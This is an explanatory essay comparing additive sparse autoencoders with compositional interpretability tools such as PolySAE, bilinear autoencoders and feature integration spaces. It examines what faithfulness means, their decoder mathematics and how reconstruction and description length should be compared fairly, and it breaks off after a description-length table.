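# Are interpretability tools that compose features more faithful to a model's computation than additive dictionaries?

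## What is being compared and what faithfulness means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for each token, using the lists from the layer before. Such a list is called an *activation*. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still experiment on, an activation has 768 numbers, and nobody can tell what they mean just by looking at them. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals, therefore usually starts by breaking each activation into parts that a person can name.

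Most tools that break an activation into features rebuild it by adding those features together. Some newer tools also let features modify one another, so that two of them together produce something that neither contributes alone. Whether the newer tools describe the network's computation more faithfully depends partly on experiments and partly on what "faithful" means, because researchers use the word for at least three different properties.

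### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. When the feature is present, its vector is part of the activation, and a stronger presence means a longer vector. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write an activation x as

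x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where each v is the vector of one feature and each a is that feature's weight. On any one token nearly all the weights are zero.

This combines a claim about addition with a claim about dimension, which Chris Olah separated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Features could add together even if each needed more than one dimension. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) showed that the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 Small. Olah thought the field could accommodate such features with little change, but that it would be "back to the drawing board" if features didn't add. Compositional tools call the claim about addition into question.

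A vector of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model seems to represent far more properties than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a possible explanation called *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two yes-or-no features. A value of 1 means that only f₁ is present, −1 means only f₂, and 0 means neither. The scheme fails when both are present, because they cancel and h is 0 again. If each feature is present independently on 1% of tokens, this failure occurs on one token in 10,000. Reading h properly takes a nonlinear step (cutting off the negative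 values). The best linear readout never recovers more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but not in the neurons of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the block in each layer that processes one token at a time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that the field misread its early evidence, and that researchers can therefore study a network's neurons without first training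 a second model to untangle them. If Cammarata is right, MLP neurons may need no dictionary of either kind, though the residual stream probably still does.

### The sparse autoencoder and the transcoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is that second model. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of mostly zero values z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the list:

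z = S(ReLU(Eᵀx + b_enc))

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each entry of z is called a *latent*. The rebuilt activation x̂ is a bias b plus the sum of each latent's value times its decoder vector. E is a matrix of learned weights, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and S enforces sparsity, for instance by keeping only the largest values. Training adjusts all the weights so that x̂ is close to x while few latents are active. The SAE in *PolySAE*'s GPT-2 Small experiments (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) had 16,384 latents for the 768 numbers in x, and 64 were active on each token.

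*L0* is the number of active features, averaged over tokens. A tool with a lower L0 describes each activation with fewer features but usually reconstructs it less accurately, so comparing two tools at different L0 is nearly meaningless.

Latents are part of the tool, and they may not match the features in the model. An SAE returns latents either way, so the match has to be tested. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each encoder design makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged. A ReLU encoder assumes that a flat boundary separates a concept from everything else. A TopK encoder, which keeps a fixed number of latents, assumes that concepts differ by angle and have the same number of dimensions. An SAE tends to miss concepts that don't fit its encoder's assumptions.

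A *transcoder* has nearly the same architecture but predicts the output of a layer (usually the MLP) from that layer's input.

### Additive and compositional, exactly

An *additive dictionary* is any decomposition whose decoder has the form of the equation for x̂ above. Raising latent i by one unit moves the reconstructed activation by dᵢ, whatever else is active. "Additive" describes only the decoder, even though every SAE also has a nonlinear step in its encoder.

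A *compositional decoder* breaks that condition. The effect of one latent depends on which others are active with it, or on the position that an element occupies in a structure. The simplest version gives each pair of latents a vector of its own:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼcᵢⱼ

The second sum, over pairs of latents, is the *interaction term*. With it, raising latent i by one unit changes the output by dᵢ plus zⱼcᵢⱼ for every other active latent j. PolySAE is a tool of this kind. The related bilinear autoencoders instead model interactions between pairs of numbers in the input activation. Setting every c to zero gives the additive dictionary, so with enough training the larger decoder should fit at least as well as the smaller one, and a slightly better fit is only weak evidence about the model.

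Koromilas and colleagues use the word "Starbucks" to motivate the interaction term. Suppose the "star" latent has the decoder vector (1, 0, 0), the "coffee" latent has (0, 1, 0), and the model's activation for Starbucks is (1, 1, 1), where the last number represents something about the brand. The two latents can only add up to (1, 1, 0), the same sum they give when a star and a coffee merely appear together. An additive dictionary therefore needs a separate latent for Starbucks, and nothing in the dictionary connects that latent to coffee. The compositional decoder can produce (1, 1, 1) by adding an interaction vector of (0, 0, 1) to the vectors for "star" and "coffee".

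The Starbucks example is a bit less decisive than it looks, because an additive dictionary could also reach (1, 1, 1) by adding a general "brand name" latent to "star" and "coffee". A product of two latents also can't distinguish a compound from two concepts that happen to occur together if the latents have the same values in both cases, since any decoder gives equal outputs for equal inputs. The product does provide a direction outside the plane of the two parts without using another latent. But the model may store Starbucks as a single item, in which case the dedicated latent is the accurate description.

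Adding word vectors together loses word order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with small vectors in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" and "jump dogs" are both [2.6, 1.5]. Likewise, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. To distinguish them, a representation has to record which *filler* (cats, dogs) occupies which *role* (subject, object). Tensor product representations do this by multiplying each role vector with its filler vector.

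An additive dictionary can also handle this case by using one latent for cats-as-subject, another for cats-as-object, and so on. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work like this, because a model would need an independent vector for every combination of word and position. With 10,000 words and three roles, that makes 30,000 vectors, while a compositional scheme needs 10,000 fillers and three roles. That number isn't prohibitive, but the objection is stronger for deeper structures, which have many more positions.

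Wattenberg and Viégas show how an additive dictionary could end up with separate latents for the same concept in different positions, even when the network does bind words to positions. Suppose the network stores an ordered pair (x, y) as x + Ay, where A is a fixed matrix that moves the second element into a different region of the space. If there are m features, a good SAE trained on these activations will probably find 2m latents, v₁ to vₘ and Av₁ to Avₘ. They call the duplicates "echo features". The dictionary reconstructs the activations well, and every latent has a sensible meaning. But the dictionary doesn't include the matrix A, so nothing in it identifies vᵢ and Avᵢ as the same concept in two positions.

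In both examples, an additive dictionary with enough latents can reconstruct the activation. The disagreement is about which parts the model uses in its computation, and a good reconstruction is not enough to determine that.

### Three senses of faithfulness

In the simplest sense, a tool is faithful if the activations it reconstructs are close to the originals, usually measured by mean squared error. This error gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, whether or not any later layer uses that variation.

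A rebuild can also be faithful to the model's behaviour. To test this, researchers replace x with x̂, run the rest of the network and compare its predictions with the original ones. They often use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical.

A tool can reconstruct a model's activations more closely without matching the model's behaviour any better. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) took Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and kept only the most active neurons of its MLP on each token. They then trained a linear map to correct the output. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but their reconstruction error remained substantially higher. The linear map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence,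 which presumably helped the neurons on that measure. Adding further correction terms lowered the reconstruction error but did not improve the KL divergence.

An SAE trained to reconstruct activations closely can waste latents on variation that has little effect on the network's output. In an experiment by Braun and others, which Shi and colleagues recount, such an SAE had 593 latents clustered around one direction in which the activations varied a lot. An SAE also trained to preserve the network's output and later activations had only two. When the experimenters replaced the activations' values along that direction with values from other inputs, at any position after the first token, the output barely changed.

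Sameness of mechanism is the most demanding of the three. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) defines the concern that a sparse replacement for part of a network might reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original. Olah illustrates this with sorting algorithms. Insertion sort takes items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Merge sort sorts small groups and then merges them into larger ones. Both turn every list into the same sorted list, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. But halfway through, insertion sort has a sorted front and an untouched back, while merge sort has a series of short sorted runs.

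One therefore tells mechanisms apart by looking inside the network or intervening partway through its computation. Shi and colleagues call an account mechanistically faithful if it predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to, and they treat preserving behaviour as a separate, weaker claim. Braun's experiment supports this distinction. SAEs trained only to preserve the network's output found different latents from one training run to the next, and the computation after them differed from the original.

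A difference in mechanism matters most on unfamiliar inputs, where two mechanisms that previously produced the same outputs may produce different ones. It also limits what an explanation applies to. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), an explanation derived from a replacement model describes the replacement first, and holds for the original only if the replacement is faithful.

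### Describing a state and describing a computation

An SAE and a transcoder can have identical architectures but support different claims. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two on FLUX.1, an image generator. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output from that same output, the transcoders predicted it from the MLP's input, and everything else was equal. The transcoders did as well or slightly better at the same L0. But an SAE supports only a claim about a state, that an activation consists of certain parts, while a transcoder supports a claim about a computation, that a layer turns certain inputs into certain outputs.

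An SAE receives its target as input, which has drawbacks as well as benefits. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a testbed with known features, the transcoder beat the SAE on every measure in every configuration, although the layer's output was exactly the kind of sparse sum that an SAE assumes. The transcoder's task also looks harder, since it doesn't receive its target as input and has to learn both what activates each latent and what that latent writes.

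Olah thinks mistakes matter less in claims about states than in claims about computation. An awkward choice of parts may make the computation hard to follow, but it won't mislead anyone about what the activation contains. A claim about computation can be wrong about the mechanism even when every latent has a clear meaning and the error is low. Olah built a small network in which a transcoder goes wrong in this way. Transcoders have some protection because they have to match the real network after each layer, much as two sorting programs are probably the same if their memory must agree after every step.

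A compositional decoder attached to an SAE describes how the network's activations are arranged. The tool multiplies latents that it computed itself, and the network never runs that multiplication. For example, the activations for Starbucks might lie just where the product of "star" and "coffee" would put them, but this would not show that an earlier layer produced them by combining a star feature with a coffee feature. A transcoder with an additive decoder can still describe a combination, because it can have a latent whose encoder fires only when both features are present in the layer's input.

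The tests run from the weakest claim to the strongest. The first measures reconstruction error, which requires only the activations. The second puts the reconstructed activations back into the model and checks the effect on its behaviour. The third edits the interaction terms to see whether the model's output depends on them. The fourth uses networks whose computation researchers already know, because these are the only networks where they can check a tool's account against the true mechanism. The last controls for flexibility, since a decoder with more freedom could do well on the earlier tests by fitting patterns that the model never uses.

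## How decoders that combine features work

A decoder with a separate interaction vector for every pair of latents would be too large to train. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. On GPT-2 Small, where each vector has 768 numbers, the interaction vectors alone would take about 103 billion parameters, compared with 124 million in the whole model. Tools that combine features therefore need a way to multiply that uses fewer parameters, and they differ mainly in where the multiplication happens. PolySAE multiplies latents in its decoder. Bilinear autoencoders multiply numbers from the activation before computing any latents. Another design puts products of latents in a separate branch beside an ordinary SAE decoder.

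### PolySAE

PolySAE keeps the usual SAE encoder, so each latent still reads a single direction in the activation. But before ranking the latents to pick the 64 active ones, Koromilas and colleagues multiply each latent's value by the length of the vector the decoder would output for that latent alone.

The decoder first mixes the 16,384 latent values z into 768 sums, p = Uᵀz, where U is a learned matrix. It then computes

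x̂ = b + C₁p + λ₂C₂(q ∗ q) + λ₃C₃(q ∗ q ∗ q)

Here q is the first 64 entries of p, and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. The learned matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ turn each result back into a vector of 768 numbers. The learned numbers λ₂ and λ₃, which start at −0.5 and 0.5, weight the quadratic and cubic terms.

The products of latents come from squaring sums. If one entry of q is 0.5z₁ + 0.2z₂, its square is 0.25z₁² + 0.2z₁z₂ + 0.04z₂², and the middle term is a product of two latents. PolySAE squares only 64 sums, but each sum can include every latent, so all 134 million pairs get an interaction vector. For latents i and j it is

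cᵢⱼ = 2λ₂C₂(uᵢ ∗ uⱼ)

where uᵢ lists the 64 weights with which latent i enters q. Cubing the same sums gives products of three latents in the same way.

After every training step, Koromilas and colleagues adjust U so that its columns have length one and are perpendicular to one another, which prevents columns from duplicating each other. This doesn't restrict the linear term, because C₁ can turn such a U into any set of decoder vectors.

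U is as large as the decoder matrix it replaces, so the extra parameters are C₁ (589,824), C₂ and C₃ (49,152 each) and the two λs. They total 688,130, or 2.7% of the roughly 25 million parameters in the SAE. Most belong to the linear term, and the weights used only for interactions come to about 0.4% of the SAE's parameters. For the three larger models, two Pythias and Gemma-2-2B, the decoder squares and cubes 128 sums instead of 64.

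This decoder can't give each pair of latents an arbitrary interaction vector, because all the interaction vectors lie in the 64-dimensional space spanned by the columns of C₂. Sharing U between the linear term and the higher-order terms imposes a stricter limit. In all four models, p has as many entries as the activation, so C₁ is square, and unless it is singular, we can recover p from the linear output C₁p. The quadratic and cubic terms depend only on p, so two different sets of latents that add up to the same vector get the same interaction term.

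PolySAE is equivalent to an additive dictionary followed by a fixed cubic correction to the sum. In the Starbucks example, the decoder would add the brand direction to (1, 1, 0) whichever latents had produced that sum. It's debatable whether this counts as combining features or as applying a nonlinear transformation to their sum. The general formula has a free vector for each pair of latents, so it can apply different corrections to different pairs even when their sums are the same.

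One can still learn a good deal about PolySAE from its weights, without running any text through it. The encoder gives each latent's input direction, the linear term gives each latent's own decoder vector, and the formula above gives the interaction vector of any pair, including pairs that never occur together. The length of cᵢⱼ measures the strength of an interaction, which can't be read from λ₂ alone because halving λ₂ and doubling C₂ leaves the output unchanged.

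The weights no longer give a fixed effect for each latent. With 64 latents active, each token has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Most of the pairs probably contribute very little, since Koromilas and colleagues counted only 292,361 pairs with a non-negligible interaction strength. They had GPT-4o-mini score 70,000 of these for how well example sentences matched the concept implied by the two latents, and 12% scored above 0.9. The prompt contained the tokens that most activate each latent and sentences in which both were active, but nothing about the interaction vector. A high score therefore means that the two latents form a sensible phrase, which could be true even if their interaction vector did nothing useful.

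### The decoder on two latents

Take the "star" and "coffee" latents of the Starbucks example, with their interaction vector (0, 0, 1) and a bias of zero. With "star" at 2 and "coffee" off, the output is (2, 0, 0). With "coffee" at 3 and "star" off, it is (0, 3, 0). With both on, the output is

(2, 0, 0) + (0, 3, 0) + 2 × 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (2, 3, 6)

An additive dictionary with the same two latents would give (2, 3, 0). In the decoder that combines features, the interaction grows faster than its parts, so doubling both latents gives (4, 6, 24).

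PolySAE has to build this product from squared sums. The middle column of the table below shows the result when it uses a single sum, (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and the decoder adds the square of that sum to the third number. Dividing by √2 gives the column of U length one. In the last column, PolySAE also uses (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and the decoder instead adds half the first square minus half the second.

| Active latents | Free interaction vector | One squared sum | Two squared sums |
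|---|---|---|---|
| star = 2 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 0) |
| coffee = 3 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 4.5) | (0, 3, 0) |
| both | (2, 3, 6) | (2, 3, 12.5) | (2, 3, 6) |

With one squared sum, the third number is no longer zero when "star" is active alone. When both latents are active, 6 of the 12.5 comes from their product and the other 6.5 from the squares of "star" and "coffee". PolySAE can remove the squares by using up a second sum, but nothing in its training objective encourages this.

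### Squares of single latents

These squares matter for any comparison with an additive dictionary. When a single latent is active at value z, PolySAE's output has the form

b + z·d + z²·s + z³·t

where s and t are fixed vectors for that latent. As the latent gets stronger, the output moves along a curve, whereas in an additive dictionary it moves along a straight line. Suppose the model represents some feature so that the activation turns slightly as the feature gets stronger, or stops growing beyond a certain point. PolySAE would fit this better than an SAE even if no two features in the model ever interacted. The squares could also correct an encoder whose values are systematically too high or too low at the top of their range.

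The 64 squares can matter even though there are 2,016 pairs, because within each sum the squares are all positive, while the products can have either sign and partly cancel. If the active latents all have the same value and the weights in U are random with an average of zero, then for every 64 units the squares add to a squared sum, the pairs typically add or subtract about 90. Trained weights aren't random, so this is only a reason not to assume that the squares are small.

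So a PolySAE's advantage over an SAE on any measure is not yet evidence that features combine. The natural control is a PolySAE without the squares of single latents. It subtracts the square of each latent's own contribution from each squared sum, which takes little compute because only 64 latents are active. The cubes of single latents also need to be removed from the cubic term. Any advantage that remained would come from combinations of latents, or at least from something that only occurs when several are active.

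### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, moved the multiplication into the latents themselves. A bilinear latent takes two readings of the activation and multiplies them:

zᵢ = (lᵢ · x)(rᵢ · x)

The tool then reconstructs the table of all products of two entries of x, written xxᵀ, instead of x. For x = (1, 2) the table is

1  2
2  4

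A bilinear autoencoder's decoder is the transpose of its encoder. It rebuilds the table by multiplying a fixed table for each latent by that latent's value and adding the results. The decoder is therefore additive, not compositional in the sense of the equation with cᵢⱼ, and all the nonlinearity is in the latents. Bilinear autoencoders still belong with the compositional tools because each latent can respond to a combination of directions in the activation, which a latent of an ordinary SAE can't do.

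A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the table xxᵀ instead of the activation x, so its output can't be put directly back into the model. A sum of tables is usually not the table of any single activation, so one would first have to find the activation whose table comes closest. One would then have to choose its sign, because x and −x have the same table.

The table is also large, with over a million entries for an activation of 1,024 numbers. Dooms and Gauderis avoid ever building it. The squared error between the reconstructed table and the true one expands into

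zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴, with Kᵢⱼ = (lᵢ · lⱼ)(rᵢ · rⱼ)

Every part of this calculation needs only dot products of ordinary vectors. With this trick, a bilinear autoencoder for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, took about ten minutes to train on a consumer graphics card.

Dooms and Gauderis measured sparsity with a density score, which is 0 for a latent that is active on a single token and 1 for a latent that is equally active on all of them. On layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, they could lower the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without any loss in reconstruction, which suggests that the products in the model's activations are sparse to some degree. About 2% of latents stayed dense. A variant that mixes the latents through a narrow bottleneck reconstructed better than the basic one in all but the first layers. They take this as a sign that latents are better described in groups than individually.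 That may be right, but the mixing matrix also adds about 33 million weights, which might explain some of the improvement.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, the follow-up by Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), treats the choice of latent as a choice among three hypotheses about the activations. In all three, xxᵀ is a sum of a few tables from a dictionary, but each hypothesis allows a different kind of table.

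The *atomic* hypothesis allows only tables that come from a single direction w. The latent is then (w · x)², which is large when the activation x has a large component along w, whether positive or negative.

Under the *composite* hypothesis, a table is a sparse, fixed mixture of atomic tables. Adding (w₁ · x)² and (w₂ · x)² gives the squared distance from the origin within a plane, so one latent can cover a whole circle, such as the circle of days of the week in GPT-2 Small. Subtracting the second from the first gives a latent that is high when w₁ is strongly present and w₂ isn't. In the experiments, composite latents shared a pool of 16,384 directions and could use 0.1% of the possible weights, or about 16 directions each on average.

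The *quadratic* hypothesis drops the limit on the mixture, so that a latent can be any quadratic function of the activation.

Dooms and colleagues trained all three kinds of latent on the even layers of Qwen 3.5 0.8B, with 8,192 latents and about 8 million tokens of web text. Quadratic latents had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by composite and then atomic latents. Results on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B were similar. This ordering is weak evidence about the models, because atomic latents are a special case of composite latents, which are a special case of quadratic latents.

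Their comparison with an ordinary SAE is harder to interpret. An SAE reconstructs x rather than xxᵀ, so they converted its error. For activations of length one, an error of s in x becomes roughly 2s − s²/2 in the table, so 0.2 becomes 0.38. After this correction, the bilinear autoencoders had a lower error than an SAE with 32 active latents in most layers. But the bilinear autoencoders were trained on the quantity being compared, while the SAE was trained to reconstruct x. The two also can't be compared at the same L0, because the SAE sets all but 32 latents to zero, while bilinear latents have no cutoff and are almost never exactly zero.

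Dooms and colleagues also argue that multi-dimensional structure is common in language models. On layer 18, five dimensions captured most of the composite latents well, though a long tail of latents were more complicated. For example, one latent's sign on the word "in" depends on whether a time or a place follows. The quadratic latents, by contrast, spread over nearly all the dimensions available to them. The number of dimensions in a latent therefore depends heavily on the constraint the experimenters imposed, and it isn't clear how much it reflects the model. In the 2025 experiments, Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 groups of latents by eye. Most concepts looked linear, but roughly half the groups had some further nonlinear structure.

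Bilinear autoencoders are the easiest of these tools to read from their weights. Each latent is a matrix whose eigenvectors give the directions it responds to. A sum of latents is a matrix of the same kind, so one can analyse a group of latents as easily as a single one, without any input text. One can also compare two autoencoders exactly. When Dooms and colleagues did this for autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity, but the individual latents agreed by only 15–50%.

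If two autoencoders capture the same structure through different latents, at most one set can match the parts that the model uses. This is a problem for anyone who wants to identify the latents with the model's own features. Dooms and colleagues respond that one should then choose a decomposition mainly for how well people can interpret it, and worry less about finding the true one. Interpretability is a reasonable aim for a tool, but this response gives up on the faithfulness of individual latents. Dooms and colleagues leave causal ablation to future work, though it could show whether the model depends on any of the latents.

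### Separate parts for identity and integration

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) starts from the idea that an activation holds information about both which concepts are present (*identity*) and how they combine (*integration*). For instance, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". The paper's tool adds together an ordinary SAE reconstruction and the outputs of a linear and a nonlinear integration part.

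The nonlinear part is a *factorization machine*, an older method for modelling pairs of inputs cheaply. Each latent fᵢ gets a learned vector vᵢ of 300 numbers, and the machine computes

½[(Σ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢfᵢ)²]

with the squares taken entry by entry. This is PolySAE's trick of squaring a sum, except that the second half removes the squares of single latents and leaves only products of different ones. (Claflin's printed formula halves only the first square, which would leave some negative squares behind. This is probably a slip in the brackets.) The result then passes through a small network with a ReLU. So the nonlinearity sits on the decoder side, as in PolySAE, but one can't read off a fixed interaction vector for each pair.

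Claflin tested the design on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, using text from Wikipedia. In the first version, the SAE was already trained, and the integration parts learned to predict what it had missed. This lowered the error on held-out text by 23%, from 0.367 for the SAE restricted to its 250 most active latents to 0.281. The linear part made up 95.5% of the correction. Training all the parts together lowered the error by more, 41%, from 0.275 for the SAE to 0.162 for the joint model, which had 50,000 latents, 1,024 of them active.

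Claflin also put the reconstructions back into the language model and measured how much its predictions changed. The table shows the improvement over the SAE alone for each integration part and for both together.

| Part added to the SAE | Reduction in KL divergence | Improvement in cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50.9% | 25.7% |
| Nonlinear | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Both | 51.9% | 26.2% |

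Claflin stresses that the nonlinear part by itself achieves about a sixth of the total gain with 3% of the parameters. But adding the products to the linear part improves KL divergence by only one percentage point and the loss by half a point.

The linear part contains no products. Adding Σ wᵢfᵢ to an SAE's Σ dᵢfᵢ gives Σ (dᵢ + wᵢ)fᵢ, so if both parts use the same active latents, together they form another additive dictionary. Most of the gain must then come from something other than combining features, perhaps the training procedure or the extra parameters. The integration parts held about a third of the joint model's 496 million parameters. Claflin allows that much larger SAEs might learn some of what the linear part captures, and that most feature computation may be low-order.

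After joint training, the latents fell into two groups. Those with small weights in the SAE part had 83% of their total weight in integration, compared with 71% for the others. Claflin interprets this as the network separating the two kinds of information. Some of the difference is probably arithmetic, because a latent with a small weight in one part will tend to have a larger share of its weight in the others. The correlation of −0.987 between the two quantities is about what one would expect if that were the main reason.

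To find out what the nonlinear part does, Claflin trained a second SAE on its internal values and looked for units that responded to the formality and emotion of a text. Of the 7,500 units, number 4022 varied most. Clamping it to different values changed the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that was not simply the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect (p = 0.027). Clamping a comparison unit or the linear part had no such effect. This is some evidence that the products influence behaviour, but it comes from one unit that Claflin had selected for its sensitivity. It is also unclear what the unit represents, because the tokens that most activated the integration units were mostly punctuation and words like "that".

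### What an additive dictionary can imitate

The results so far mostly concern fit, and an additive dictionary with enough latents can match anything a compositional decoder produces on feature combinations in the training data. Suppose the compositional decoder adds zᵢzⱼcᵢⱼ whenever latents i and j are both active. The additive dictionary can use a separate latent for that pair, with decoder vector cᵢⱼ and value zᵢzⱼ, and the two outputs will be identical.

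The encoder then has to compute the product from the activation. This is easy if both features can be read from the activation and are always either 0 or 1, because ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. If the features vary in strength, this ReLU only approximates the product. For example, when both features are 0.5, the product is 0.25 but the ReLU gives 0. More latents for the same pair, with different thresholds, would improve the approximation.

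In the extreme case, a dictionary could memorise its data. If all activations have the same length, a latent can use one activation as its encoder direction and a threshold just below a perfect match, so that it fires only on that activation. A dictionary with one such latent for every activation would have no reconstruction error and an L0 of 1, but it would explain nothing.

Koromilas and colleagues accept that an SAE with enough capacity can hold separate features for words, parts of words and whole phrases, and reconstruct well. They object that, as in the Starbucks example, nothing connects a compound to its parts. The disagreement is therefore also about how many features each tool needs and how each handles combinations that were not in its training data.

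A compositional decoder can save many more parameters on pairs of words than on words in three roles, since a hundred adjectives and a hundred nouns make 10,000 combinations from only 200 parts. The actual saving depends on how many combinations matter. On GPT-2 Small, each extra SAE latent adds 1,537 parameters, so PolySAE's additional parameters would be enough for about 448 latents, each dedicated to one combination. If a few hundred compounds account for most of the nonadditive structure in the activations, giving each one its own latent takes about as many parameters as PolySAE adds. If there are tens of thousands, PolySAE's decoder needs far fewer, provided that 64 squared sums can express them.

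The tools differ more on combinations that are missing from the training data. An additive dictionary that has no latent for a pair can only add the two parts. PolySAE has an interaction vector for every pair, and the pairs it saw in training largely determine the vectors for those it didn't. With a single squared sum, for example, the interaction strength of two latents is proportional to the product of their weights. If the strengths are 2 for a and b, 3 for a and d, and 4 for c and b, then the strength for c and d has to be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, even if c and d have never appeared together. With 64 sums the constraint is looser, but the decoder still predicts how unseen pairs interact, and researchers can test this by keeping some combinations out of the training data.

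Regular combinations, such as a verb with the ending "-ing", are fairer for such a test, because the model itself could be applying a rule to words it has rarely seen in that form. "Starbucks" would be a poor choice because nothing about stars and coffee implies a company. A model presumably has to store that connection separately, and a decoder that generalised from it might also turn "moon" and "tea" into a brand.

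## Comparing reconstruction error at equal cost

If a model's features interact, a decoder with interaction terms should be able to rebuild its activations more accurately than an additive one. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error,

MSE = E[‖x − x̂‖²]

where E is the average over tokens and ‖x − x̂‖² adds up the squared differences between the entries of the original activation and those of the rebuilt one. (Some researchers also divide by the number of entries.) Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the MSE by 100, so errors from different models aren't comparable. Explained variance removes the scale:

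explained variance = 1 − E[‖x − x̂‖²] / Var(x)

Here Var(x) is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a tool that always outputs the mean scores 0.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses this definition. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) replaces the MSE with the variance of the error, so a tool whose output is off by the same vector on every token still scores 1. Suppose the activations have a variance of 10, the MSE is 2, and the average error vector has a squared length of 0.5. The tool scores 0.80 under the first definition and 0.85 under the second, and a reader could easily mistake the difference for an improvement in the tool.

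### What has to be equal

A fair comparison needs the same L0, but L0 doesn't count the 2,016 pair terms that PolySAE computes from 64 active latents. Leaving them out is defensible because the 64 values determine the products. But PolySAE needs extra weights to turn those products into vectors, so the number of decoder parameters has to match too, or the additive dictionary should get more latents to make up the difference. The number of latents also matters because a wider dictionary usually reconstructs better at the same L0.

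For a fair comparison, both tools also need the same training tokens and tuning effort. Tuning effort is the hardest of these to check. If researchers try ten settings of a new tool and only one of the old, they can pick the best of ten results for the new tool, which can make it look better even if it isn't.

Even at equal L0, some tools allow more combinations of active latents than others. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares SAEs with tools whose latents come in blocks that switch on and off together. Specifying which 64 of 16,384 latents are active takes about 600 bits. If the latents form 4,096 blocks of four, specifying which 16 blocks are active takes only about 148 bits, though 64 latents are still active. An SAE allows any combination of latents, so it should reconstruct better. *Structuring Sparsity* therefore counts bits instead of latents, and finds that blocks of two to four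 dimensions give the shortest descriptions of visual concepts.

### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, worked out this way of counting for SAEs. Imagine sending a model's activations to a friend, who has to rebuild them to within some agreed error. You send the decoder once, and then a code for each token that lists the active latents and their values. The description length is the total number of bits:

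description length = bits for the decoder + bits for the codes

Among tools that meet the agreed error, the best is the one with the shortest total description. A more flexible decoder takes more bits to describe, so it shortens the total only if it saves more bits than that in the codes.

With D latents and B bits for each value, a token's code takes at most about L0 × (B + log₂D) bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that an SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits but avoid the SAE's reconstruction error. They also consider a dictionary that memorises every possible text of 128 tokens, with an L0 of 1. They put its code at 13,993 bits, apparently by multiplying B by log₂D instead of adding them as in the formula. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still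 longer than the SAE's code, and the decoder would be too large to send.

We can compare additive and compositional decoders using the earlier example of a hundred adjectives and a hundred nouns. Each activation has 768 numbers and contains one adjective and one noun, always at full strength. We assume that each of the 10,000 pairs also adds its own vector, and that 64 squared sums can express all these vectors. An additive dictionary can then reconstruct every activation with one latent per pair. A compositional decoder needs 200 latents, two of them active, plus 61,952 weights for the interactions. At 8 bits per weight, the two decoders need the following numbers of bits.

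| | Decoder | Code per token | Total for 1 million tokens | Total for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 10,000 latents | 61.4 million bits | 13.3 bits | 75 million bits | 1,390 million bits |
| Compositional, 200 latents | 1.7 million bits | 15.3 bits | 17 million bits | 1,530 million bits |

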